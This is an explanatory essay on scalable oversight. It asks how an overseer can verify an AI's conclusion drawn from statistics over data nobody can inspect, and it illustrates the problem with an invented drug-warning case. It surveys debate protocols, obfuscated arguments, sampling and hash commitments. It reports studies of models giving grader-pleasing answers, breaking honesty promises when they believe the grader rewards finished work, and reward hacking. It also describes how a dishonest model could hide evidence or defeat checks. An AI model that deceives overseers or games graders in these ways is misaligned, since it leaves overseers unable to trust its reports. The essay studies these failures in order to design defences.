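# Overseeing conclusions that depend on statistics from data no overseer can inspect

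## What makes these claims hard to check?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do or work faster than they can follow. One of its harder cases arises when a model reaches a true and important conclusion from a pattern across millions or billions of records, where no single record proves the point and no person could read them all. The overseer, who may be a person or a trusted system, must still decide whether to accept the claim and act on it. The claim rests on an aggregate statistic, which describes many records together, such as a rate, a correlation or an entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the records are).

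Research on scalable oversight has seen little practical use so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

In an invented medical case, a model advises against giving drug A to people who carry gene variant M. It cites 200 million health records, including those of 40,000 carriers who took the drug. Of these carriers, 72 had a liver injury, compared with the 40 expected at the ordinary rate of 0.10%.

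The observed rate is 0.18%, which amounts to 32 more injuries than expected. If carriers had the ordinary risk and injuries were independent of one another, the count would vary around 40 with a standard deviation of about 6.3 (the square root of 40). A count of 72 or more would occur roughly three times in a million. If the reported count is correct, chance is a poor explanation for it.

None of this is visible in any one record. An injured carrier's file shows a patient who took a drug and later had a liver injury, which happens to one patient in a thousand anyway. About 40 of the 72 injured carriers would probably have had the injury without M, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the rest. Reading the whole collection at a minute per record would take one person nearly 1,700 working years. Reading only the 40,000 carriers' files would take about four months, which is feasible,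 but the reader would have to trust the model that those are all the carriers who took the drug, and that depends on what is in the other 199,960,000 records.

Before acting on the warning, the overseer has to establish three things:

- The data are genuine and relevant. Real patients stand behind the records, nobody has added, altered or dropped any, and the patients resemble the ones whom the advice will affect.
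- The statistic is the correct result of a calculation over those data. Anyone who counts properly gets 40,000 and 72.
- The conclusion follows from the statistic. The drug causes the extra injuries in carriers, 0.10% is the right rate to compare them with, and the harm is large enough to outweigh whatever good the drug does.

The data, the calculation, and the inference drawn from the result can each be faulty while the other two are sound. Someone can plant 32 false injury reports without causing any error in the arithmetic. A program that counts patients twice when they change hospitals can produce a wrong total from genuine data. A correct count of genuine records will still mislead if doctors tend to prescribe drug A to carriers who already had liver problems.

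### Computed and learned statistics

So far the warning rests on a computed statistic, meaning that an explicit procedure ran over a stored dataset and someone with access could run it again. The procedure selects the people who carry M and took A, then divides the number of liver injuries among them by the number of people. If a second run gives 58 injuries where the model reported 72, something is wrong, and the discrepancy gives investigators a place to start.

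Now suppose the same model gives the same warning with no database behind it. A doctor asks about a patient, and the model replies that carriers of M should avoid drug A. The model was trained on an enormous amount of text, perhaps including case reports, discharge summaries and patients' forum posts, in which carriers who took the drug fared slightly worse. Training adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict that text better, and the association ended up in the weights. A regularity that a model absorbs during training, with no record of a calculation, is called a learned statistic. There may never have been figures like the 40,000 or the 72. If the doctor asks for reasons, the model can write a fluent justification, but it does so after the fact, and nothing guarantees that the justification describes what happened in training.

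In small laboratory tests, language models have already drawn statistical conclusions from their training data. Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), trained models on the outcomes of individual coin flips and found that the models could then say whether the coin was biased. In another test, the training documents gave only distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model worked out that the city was Paris. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes such results as inductive out-of-context reasoning, the ability to infer common patterns from observations scattered through training data. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models faced with complex structures. They could tell when a model was wrong because they had built the tasks and knew the answers, but an overseer who cannot inspect the data has no known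 answers to check against.

All of the overseer's tasks are harder in this second version because the relevant data are mixed with everything else in a training corpus. The overseer has no procedure to repeat, and the conclusion is given without the statistic that is supposed to support it.

### Two ways of knowing things

In *Debate update* (2020), which reports experiments on whether people can judge arguments between better-informed debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano offer a hypothesis that helps explain the difficulty. They suggest that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step about implications, as in logic or computation. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as a clinician does when recognising a sick patient from experience, or a statistician does when formally updating probabilities.

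A generalisation from data may be wrong without containing any step that a checker could point to as the error. In step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, a false conclusion means that at least one premise or step is false, and a checker who finds it can stop. Finding it is sometimes hard. Barnes and Christiano's main result is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

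In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Barnes described the difficult kind of knowledge as a heuristic that worked on all the training data and seems reasonable in advance. If a model defends an answer with such a heuristic, it is unclear how anyone can check it without going back through all the data to see whether the heuristic did work, which is too much work to repeat for every such question. In her example from physics, one person says that using conservation of energy on a certain problem is more likely to succeed than adding up the forces. She has no logical argument for this, only her experience with many problems. Her opponent has also tried many problems and reports the opposite. In principle, they could repeatedly halve the set of past problems until they reached one they disagreed about. Barnes calls this impractical, and it would also require records that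 people who learn from experience rarely keep.

Human experts often reach conclusions that others cannot easily check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can reasonably be 90% confident in far more conclusions than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with a written argument whose every step a layperson could verify. This is partly because experts think with concepts that laypeople lack. Experts also trust those concepts partly because of long experience, which means they are generalising from data.

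Even when a conclusion can be broken into steps that humans can judge, there may be too many steps to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the computational theory of debate, explains why such steps should exist. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and by the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The human-checkable version should therefore not be exponentially longer than the AI's own, but it can still be impractically long. If the length squares, a heuristic of one million steps becomes a trillion steps. The essay describes a worrying case in which the human-checkable version is about as long as the entire pre-training dataset, while the model uses a short heuristic it learned in training. The learned drug warning could easily be such a case, since the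 model answers in a second but the justification is the whole corpus.

Using a computed statistic involves both step-by-step work and generalisation, so the split between these two ways of knowing does not quite match the split between computed and learned statistics. The counting takes 200 million steps, each of them trivial. Generalisation comes in only at the end, when someone infers that the next carrier who takes the drug will face the raised risk. The computed version of the warning therefore looks much more tractable than the learned one. Its difficulties are the number of steps and the lack of access to the records, and an overseer can hope to find ways around both. For the learned version, Barnes and Christiano concluded that people would need some way to trust what a model has generalised from its data. They pointed to research on "learning the prior", which tries to put such knowledge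 into a form humans can judge.

### Answers that merely look right

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that an overseer could, by default, avoid checking claims by training the model to report honestly what it has learned. Christiano informally defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable facts would come to report it as well without further effort. For example, people can check what Alice will say next by waiting to hear it, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, even though a model that predicts her words very well may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts. Similarly, the balance printed on a bank statement is accessible, but the amount of money its owner really has is not. In the drug case, anyone with permission can check what a patient's file says about liver injury. Whether M raises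 the risk is much less accessible, and if the only support is a learned statistic, it may remain inaccessible until someone runs a new study.

Christiano then considers training a model to answer both kinds of question, with developers rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent answers where they cannot. An honest model, which translates what it has learned into words, does well. So does a model that gives whichever answer it predicts its trainer will like best, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Because the score depends only on things the trainers can observe, a model that predicts their judgments well enough will do at least as well as the honest model.

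When trainers judge answers correctly, an honest model and a model that predicts their approval score the same, so training has no basis for preferring the honest one. When trainers make mistakes, the honest model scores lower. Suppose doctors grade 1,000 answers about drug safety and share a false belief that affects 20 of them. A model that knows the truth and reports it scores 980, while one that predicts the doctors' approval scores 1,000. Barnes made the same point to Filan, saying that mistakes and quirks in training data favour a model that reasons about the training process over one that tries to describe the world. Christiano adds that the approval-predicting model may also be simpler to learn, since the honest model needs extra machinery to turn its internal knowledge into statements.

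Christiano calls the argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that someone can find a solution through one of its gaps. One possible gap is that the instrumental policy does extra computation, because it first computes what is true and then what to say, so a training process that favours less computation might favour honesty. He worries that developers cannot just replace the preference for simple models with a preference for models that use less computation, because simplicity seems important to making models capable. Weak models may also be safe for now because they do not understand their trainers well enough to exploit them, but this protection shrinks as models improve.

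Christiano pointed out that a model that seeks a good grade and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish the two in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of the same snapshot on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences. They then gave each copy a task in which it had to break an explicit promise of honesty or leave the work unfinished. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%.

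The experiment covered promises and coding, and the models lacked the safety training that a released product would get, so these percentages don't show how often a model would distort a medical warning. The trend is more worrying, because sensitivity to the grader grew during training. Christiano said in his November 2026 Toronto lectures that AI systems are already adjusting their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In an interview that month with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he expected better graders to help for the next few model generations, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

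The doctor could have received the same warning from a model that learned a real pattern involving M and drug A, or from one that learned that cautious advice about genes and drugs tends to please doctors.

### Provers and verifiers

A good check would therefore work whichever of those models made the claim. In theoretical computer science, the powerful but untrusted party that makes a claim is called the prover, and the weaker party that checks it is called the verifier. In the drug example, the model is the prover. The overseer can act as the verifier or give that job to a trusted program, but the overseer still decides whether to accept the claim.

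How well a check works depends on its completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover who is right and follows the rules can get the claim accepted. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does. Either is easy to get alone, since a verifier can accept everything for perfect completeness or reject everything for perfect soundness. Carefully recounting all 200 million records would give both for the count, but the overseer was trying to avoid that work, so the amount of work a check takes matters as much as its error rates.

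A check that catches false claims with "high probability" can still miss some, but repeating it can reduce the error. If a false claim survives one round of checking 10% of the time, it survives three independent rounds 0.1% of the time. Human checkers add another source of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and tracks how often each round's check passes a false claim and how often the human carries it out incorrectly. If the human makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, the false claim could survive one round up to 15% of the time and all three up to about 0.34% of the time. This assumes that mistakes in one round are independent of mistakes in the others. A doctor who misunderstands the same term every time gains much less from repeating the check.

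Soundness also applies only to the exact statement being checked. "This stored dataset contains 72 carriers who took drug A and had a liver injury" is a statement about a count, and a sound check can settle it even if somebody forged half the records. "Drug A harms carriers of M" is a claim about patients, so establishing it also requires the other two things on the overseer's list. The learned warning contains only the claim about patients, with no dataset or count that a verifier could check first.

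## Can debate between models settle such a claim?

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Developers would train the two models by rewarding whichever one the judge favours. As *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) summarises the idea, a model then has an incentive to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. The judge can choose between the answers of two models that have both worked on the problem without having to solve it.

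In the drug example, one model would defend the warning about drug A, an equally capable model would attack it, and the overseer would judge. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can point to anything specific.

### Checking one step of a computation

The 2018 proposal came with a theorem about how much a judge could verify, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped that assumption for computations that a model can write out in full. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than the computation itself requires, while the judge does far less. The simplest version has three steps:

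1. One model, the proposer, writes out every step of the computation and its result.
2. The other model, the critic, accepts the result or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If the step is wrong, the proposer loses. If it is right, the proposer wins.

The critic can find a wrong step in any false result by running the computation itself, while a true result survives because every step the critic could choose is correct. If the judge checks a single step reliably, completeness and soundness are both perfect. For a computation of T steps, each debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar savings with only one model.

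For the drug count, the proposer would write a ledger with one line for each of the 200 million records. Each line would record whether the patient carries M, took drug A and had a liver injury, and would update the running totals. Suppose the true number of injured carriers is 58 and the proposer reports 72. Then either at least 14 lines contain a false mark, or a running total increases somewhere by more than it should. The critic does its own count and names a bad line, and the overseer opens one record or checks one addition. Without a critic, an overseer checking lines at random would need to check more than 13 million, on average, to find one of 14 bad ones. The ledger also addresses the worry about reading only the 40,000 carriers' files, because any carrier the proposer left out still has a line that the critic can point to.

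*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. It treats a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each. The judge reads the position of the disputed gate and three more bits for its claimed output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, that makes log₂(s) + 3 bits. If the drug count takes 100 gates per record (a guess), the circuit has 20 billion gates and the judge reads about 38 bits. A thousand times as many records would add ten more bits. The proposer's transcript, however, grows in proportion to the computation.

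The overseer still needs access to the one disputed record and a guarantee that it comes from the dataset both models counted. Debate about the ledger settles only the count, not whether the records are genuine.

Some steps may need human judgement, such as deciding whether a confusing file describes a liver injury at all. The 2023 paper gives a protocol for such steps, using a review of studies on caffeine and learning as an example. The proposer excludes a study and states a 75% probability that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in those judgements. If every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final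 answer changes by less than K times δ.

Counts of rare events do badly by this measure. If raters become just 0.04 percentage points more likely to see a liver injury in each file, they will find 16 more injuries in the 40,000 carriers' files, half the excess behind the warning. If a shift that small can reduce a likely verdict to a 50% chance, K is above 1,000 and the judge needs millions of ratings. Debate suits the drug count much better if the records have coded fields that need no interpretation.

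### When the reason is a pattern in the training data

If the warning is a learned statistic, the proposer has no itemized record of the evidence to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say that their theorems apply only to computations that a human could have verified by reading the whole transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that for a heuristic learned in training, that transcript may be as long as the pre-training dataset. A guarantee that the honest debater needs to do little more work than the computation itself requires is then useless in practice, because the computation is enormous.

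A natural remedy is to expand only the disputed step. The proposer writes the argument in its own terms, including heuristic steps that no human could judge. The critic picks one of these steps, the proposer expands it into steps that humans can check, and the critic picks one of those for the judge to check. If an argument has 1,000 heuristic steps and each expands into a million checkable ones, the proposer writes out about a million steps instead of a billion.

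With the learned warning, though, the disputed step is "in everything I was trained on, carriers who took this drug did slightly worse", and breaking it into smaller claims means going through the training corpus. Barnes has argued that debate could answer such questions only by including subtrees the size of the whole training dataset at arbitrary points in the tree of claims, which she considers a ridiculous amount of compute. If the corpus held 10 billion documents, every debate that depended on one such hunch would send the models back through all of them, and training by debate takes a great many debates.

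If this were done anyway, the models would produce a tally of the corpus, so the statistic would be computed rather than learned. The critic could then dispute individual documents. But the tally would require judging, for every relevant forum post and case report, whether the patient was a carrier and whether the drug was really responsible. This would make the problem with rare events and fuzzy judgements worse.

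### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Unfolding a single branch also relies on the critic knowing which branch contains the error. Barnes and Christiano show how this can fail with the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes and was chosen to be hard to factor. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that quickly shows the number is composite without revealing its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two separate claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

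At least one of those claims is false, and both debaters know it. But the honest debater cannot say which, because that requires information about the factors that it has no efficient way to get. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can claim that the honest proof must also contain an error somewhere. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits each range again. After 20 rounds of halving there are about a million ranges, and at most two contain a factor. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

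Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, since a judge could learn that checking the primality proof is far easier than factoring. They worry more about a general recipe for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, two rounds produce four claims and ten rounds produce 1,024. In either case exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

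Aggregate statistics allow a similar trick without any cryptography. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that drug A is safe for carriers, so it divides the 40,000 carriers into 1,000 groups of 40 and claims that no group shows any sign of extra harm. If the 72 injuries fall at random, about 93% of the groups contain no injury, compared with 96% at the ordinary rate. The judge can check group after group without finding a sign of extra harm. The honest debater can respond that "no group shows harm" does not imply "the drug does no harm", and demand the total number of injuries. This response isn't available for a learned statistic, because no one has group counts to add up.

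In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. The first judges they recruited online did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. Dishonest debaters used evasion and ambiguous wording, so the team wrote rules against both. One rule allowed cross-examination of a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made a statement. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

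These rules did not prevent obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and the only way to find the flaw was to go through every claim. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect. These demonstrations came from people trying to break the method and don't give a failure rate. When a reader asked whether other experts could spot the flaws in the transcripts, the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically.

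An honest debater might still win by persuading the judge that an opponent would find any flaw in an argument of this kind. Sometimes the debater knows this but cannot explain why, because the reason is an intuition formed from many examples. The opponent can then report the opposite experience, as in Barnes's physics example, and the judge cannot compare the two. The doctor would face the same problem if one model said that carriers did worse across its training data and another said that it had picked up no such pattern. In the discussion under the 2020 post, Barnes concluded that debate probably works poorly for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

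Lies of this kind may be harder to sustain than the RSA example suggests. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* agreed that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" is a central sort of argument to worry about. But the commenter suspected that a lie about such knowledge might soon contradict itself, even in a bad case such as translation by a model that has seen only one of the languages. A false account of a whole language has to fit a huge number of sentences. A lie behind the warning seems easier to sustain, because it concerns only one drug and one gene variant and so has much less to fit.

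### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered the obfuscation problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. Three new co-authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version.

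The prover states an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges a claim directly. At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. If the prover correctly predicted the direction of the discrepancy, it earns points in proportion to the discrepancy's size, and the estimator loses the same number.

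Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick an estimate that is wrong, but it will probably pick one for a true subclaim, where 90% is off by only 0.1. If it repeats the tactic on that subclaim, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

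The theorem shows that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always keep a dishonest prover's average score low. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

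An honest prover can win only if it knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion above it changes with probability at most ρ times ε, for some modest number ρ. Without this requirement, an estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion while being slightly wrong about each subclaim, and the prover would have only small errors to point out. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it errs towards rejecting truths rather than accepting falsehoods.

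Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the question of whether most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. The same reasoning gives ρ = p/(p − ½) when a share p of the evidence supports the conclusion. At 60% support ρ is 6, and at 52% it is 26. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates at two-thirds support and 12 million at 52%. A large body of weak evidence can therefore be stable if it leans clearly one way, but a learned statistic may well consist of a very slight lean across very many documents.

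The drug count also shows that stability can depend on which answer is true. An honest warning of a rare harm is much easier to defend than an honest reassurance that the harm is absent. Suppose 72 of the 40,000 carriers had a liver injury and an honest model claims that at least 60 did. Overturning that claim requires discrediting 13 of the 72 injuries, so ρ is about 5.5. Now suppose the true number is 40 and an honest model claims that fewer than 60 carriers were injured. Twenty missed injuries among the other 39,960 files would overturn that claim. An estimator can allow for that many while giving each file only a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one, so ρ is about 2,000.

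In practice the prover could not offer 40,000 subclaims at once. It could repeatedly split the records in half and claim an exact count for each half, but then both counts have to be right at every level. ρ is therefore 2 at each of 28 levels, which means 2^28, or about 270 million, debates. That is more than the number of records, so the plain ledger works better for an exact count over a stored dataset.

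*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It leaves open how often real questions meet that condition. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that evidence from an AI can look independent when it all comes from one source. It also says that most practical computations are likely to contain at least one unstable point, such as an early decision about what the question means.

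In such a debate, a prover could defend the learned warning only with evidence that a human expert could assess, such as published case reports, a plausible biological mechanism and similar reactions to related drugs. If this evidence clearly supported the warning, the overseer would have a decent reason to heed it. But this would be a new argument for the same conclusion, and the regularity in the model's weights would serve only to determine which conclusion the prover argued for.

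In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She understood its stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also pointed out that models may learn things for which there is no argument humans can understand. But she allowed that the 2020 debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

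In the same discussion, Irving explained that the protocol needs the estimator to have the same heuristics as the prover, which in practice means using the same model or a similar one. This keeps the prover from hiding flaws that only it can detect. But two copies of one model also share any false regularity they learned from the corpus. If both had learned a mistaken link between M and liver injury, the estimator would have no basis for challenging it, and the judge would hear no objection.

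### How judges do in experiments

Much of the evidence in favour of debate comes from reading tests in which the debaters can see a passage and the judge cannot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. With a hidden passage, debate beats consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues for an answer assigned to it. Without one, debate does not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the success with hidden passages to debaters showing the judge evidence from the text. The critic does something similar by pointing to a line of the ledger, but a debater with a learned statistic has no such passage to quote.

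Carro and colleagues' own experiments come closer to the learned case, because the debaters had no hidden document and their advantage was what they had learned in training. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

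Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Panels of judges with weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate clearly helped, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The questions were also about documented facts, for which a debater can cite particular events. On questions about a related subtopic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0).

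An overseer might prefer to delegate the judging to a trusted model, but debate had mixed effects on model judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

Training models through debate may be more useful than holding debates between finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to maximise the judge's score, the score kept rising while the model's true accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate training prevented this fall, although accuracy levelled off below what training on the correct answers achieved. The result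 bears directly on Christiano's worry that models will learn to give whatever answer the grader will score highly. But the researchers could see the fall only because they had the correct answers, and they say the most critical open issue is whether the method transfers to questions without checkable answers.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first full implementation of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

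Barnes has urged experimenters to ask whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard, 57.6% is far below what a doctor could act on. In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau proposed an experiment that would test heuristic knowledge more directly. Only the debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they would argue to a judge about whether the proof uses some other named theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. The judge would have to decide whose sense to trust, much as the doctor would if two models reported opposite patterns from the same corpus.

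## What can a random sample of the data show?

An overseer who cannot tell which debater to believe can look at some of the data directly. One person cannot read 200 million health records but can read several thousand, which is enough to check many claims as long as the records are chosen at random.

Suppose the model reports that half the patients in the database take a prescription medicine. The overseer draws n records at random and works out the share who do. If the true share is p, the sample's share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. That distance is the margin of error, E. Solving for n gives

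n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/E)²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so planners who know nothing about p use that value. The textbook chapter *8.3 Sample Size Calculation for a Proportion* shows that a margin of error of two percentage points requires 2,401 records, and that halving the margin quadruples the sample. A margin of one point therefore requires 9,604 records, which one person reading full-time at a minute per record would finish in about a month.

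The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula because the chance of drawing a patient who takes medicine depends on the share of such patients, not on the number of records. A correction for finite datasets replaces n with nN/(n + N − 1), where N is the total number of records. It cuts the required sample from 9,604 to about 4,900 if there are only 10,000 records, but by less than one record if there are 200 million.

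Election officials use the same property in risk-limiting audits, which Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain. Auditors read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. When the winner's reported share of the vote is 60%, they can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else, and stop once it passes 9.9. This leaves at most a 10% chance of letting a wrong result stand. In 2008 Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. An audit could have confirmed his win with about 97 ballots. If his reported share had been 52%, the expected number would have been 3,860.

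### When the cases are rare

The drug warning depends on a very small share of the records. A random sample of 10,000 from the 200 million records would contain about two carriers of M who took drug A, and more than 99% of such samples would contain no injured carrier. The overseer would almost certainly see no injured carriers whether the database held 72 of them or 40.

A margin of error of one percentage point is useless here, because the injured carriers make up only 0.000036% of the records. For a margin no wider than the excess of 32 injuries, the formula requires a sample of about 42.5 million records, even with the correction for a finite dataset. Some other aggregate statistics, such as entropy and the number of distinct values, also need far larger samples than the share of records with a common trait does.

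Sampling helps even less with the learned version of the warning. If 10,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion mentioned M and drug A together, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including one of them.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling. Someone divides the records into groups, called strata, and the overseer samples each group at a different rate. If the 40,000 carriers who took the drug form their own stratum, about 8,500 of their files would give the same precision as 42.5 million files drawn from the whole database.

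But someone has to sort all 200 million records first, and if the model does it, the overseer is trusting the model again. Suppose 72,000 carriers took the drug and the model left 32,000 uninjured ones out of the stratum. The true injury rate would be the ordinary 0.10%, but the overseer could read 8,500 genuine files, correctly estimate the stratum's rate at about 0.18%, and accept a false warning.

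An overseer can guard against this by sampling the other stratum too. If 32,000 carriers who took the drug were hidden among the remaining 199,960,000 records, a random sample of about 19,000 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

A model that hides injuries is much harder to catch. Suppose it reports 40 injured carriers and calls the drug safe, while 32 more are mislabeled in the large stratum. The same 19,000 draws would almost certainly miss all 32. If the sample did include one, it would represent about 10,500 records, and the estimate would jump from 40 injuries to more than 10,000.

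Researchers who measure deforestation have the same problem. They use satellite maps to divide land into strata, then inspect sample sites in each. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* warns that sites where forest has changed, but which the map shows as stable, can add considerable uncertainty, especially where the intact forest is large relative to the change. In a chapter on estimating areas, Olofsson explains that adding up the map's labels instead of inspecting sites gives a wrong total, because nothing corrects for the classifier's mistakes. If the overseer samples every stratum at random, wrong labels don't bias the estimate, but they can make it too imprecise to use.

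### Fixing the data before the draw

All this assumes that the overseer can draw the records itself. A hospital network or an AI company may refuse to hand them over, and the prover might offer examples instead. Twenty files of injured carriers, however persuasive they looked, wouldn't show whether the database held 72 such files or 40, because the prover could produce twenty in either case. A random sample doesn't help much if the prover draws it, since the prover can keep drawing until it likes the result. If the overseer names the positions, the prover can write suitable records once it knows which ones to show.

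The prover therefore has to fix the dataset before anyone knows which records the overseer will ask for. It can do this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. Ralph Merkle's patent *Method of providing digital signatures*, filed in 1979, arranges such hashes in a tree. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

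```
                  root
          /                  \
       h1234                h5678
      /     \              /     \
    h12     h34          h56     h78
   /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
  h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The check then runs as follows:

1. The prover hashes each record to get h1 to h8. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and continues upwards until one hash is left, the root.
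2. The prover sends the overseer the root and the number of records. The root is the commitment.
3. The overseer picks a position at random, say 6.
4. The prover sends record 6 along with h5, h78 and h1234. These three hashes are the record's authentication path.
5. The overseer hashes record 6 to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result matches the root, record 6 is the one the prover committed to.

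The prover would need two inputs with the same hash to replace record 6 with a more convenient one. The path grows by one hash each time the dataset doubles, so for 200 million records it has 28 hashes, or about 900 bytes. If two models compute the same root before they debate, the overseer can also be sure that a disputed record comes from the dataset they both counted.

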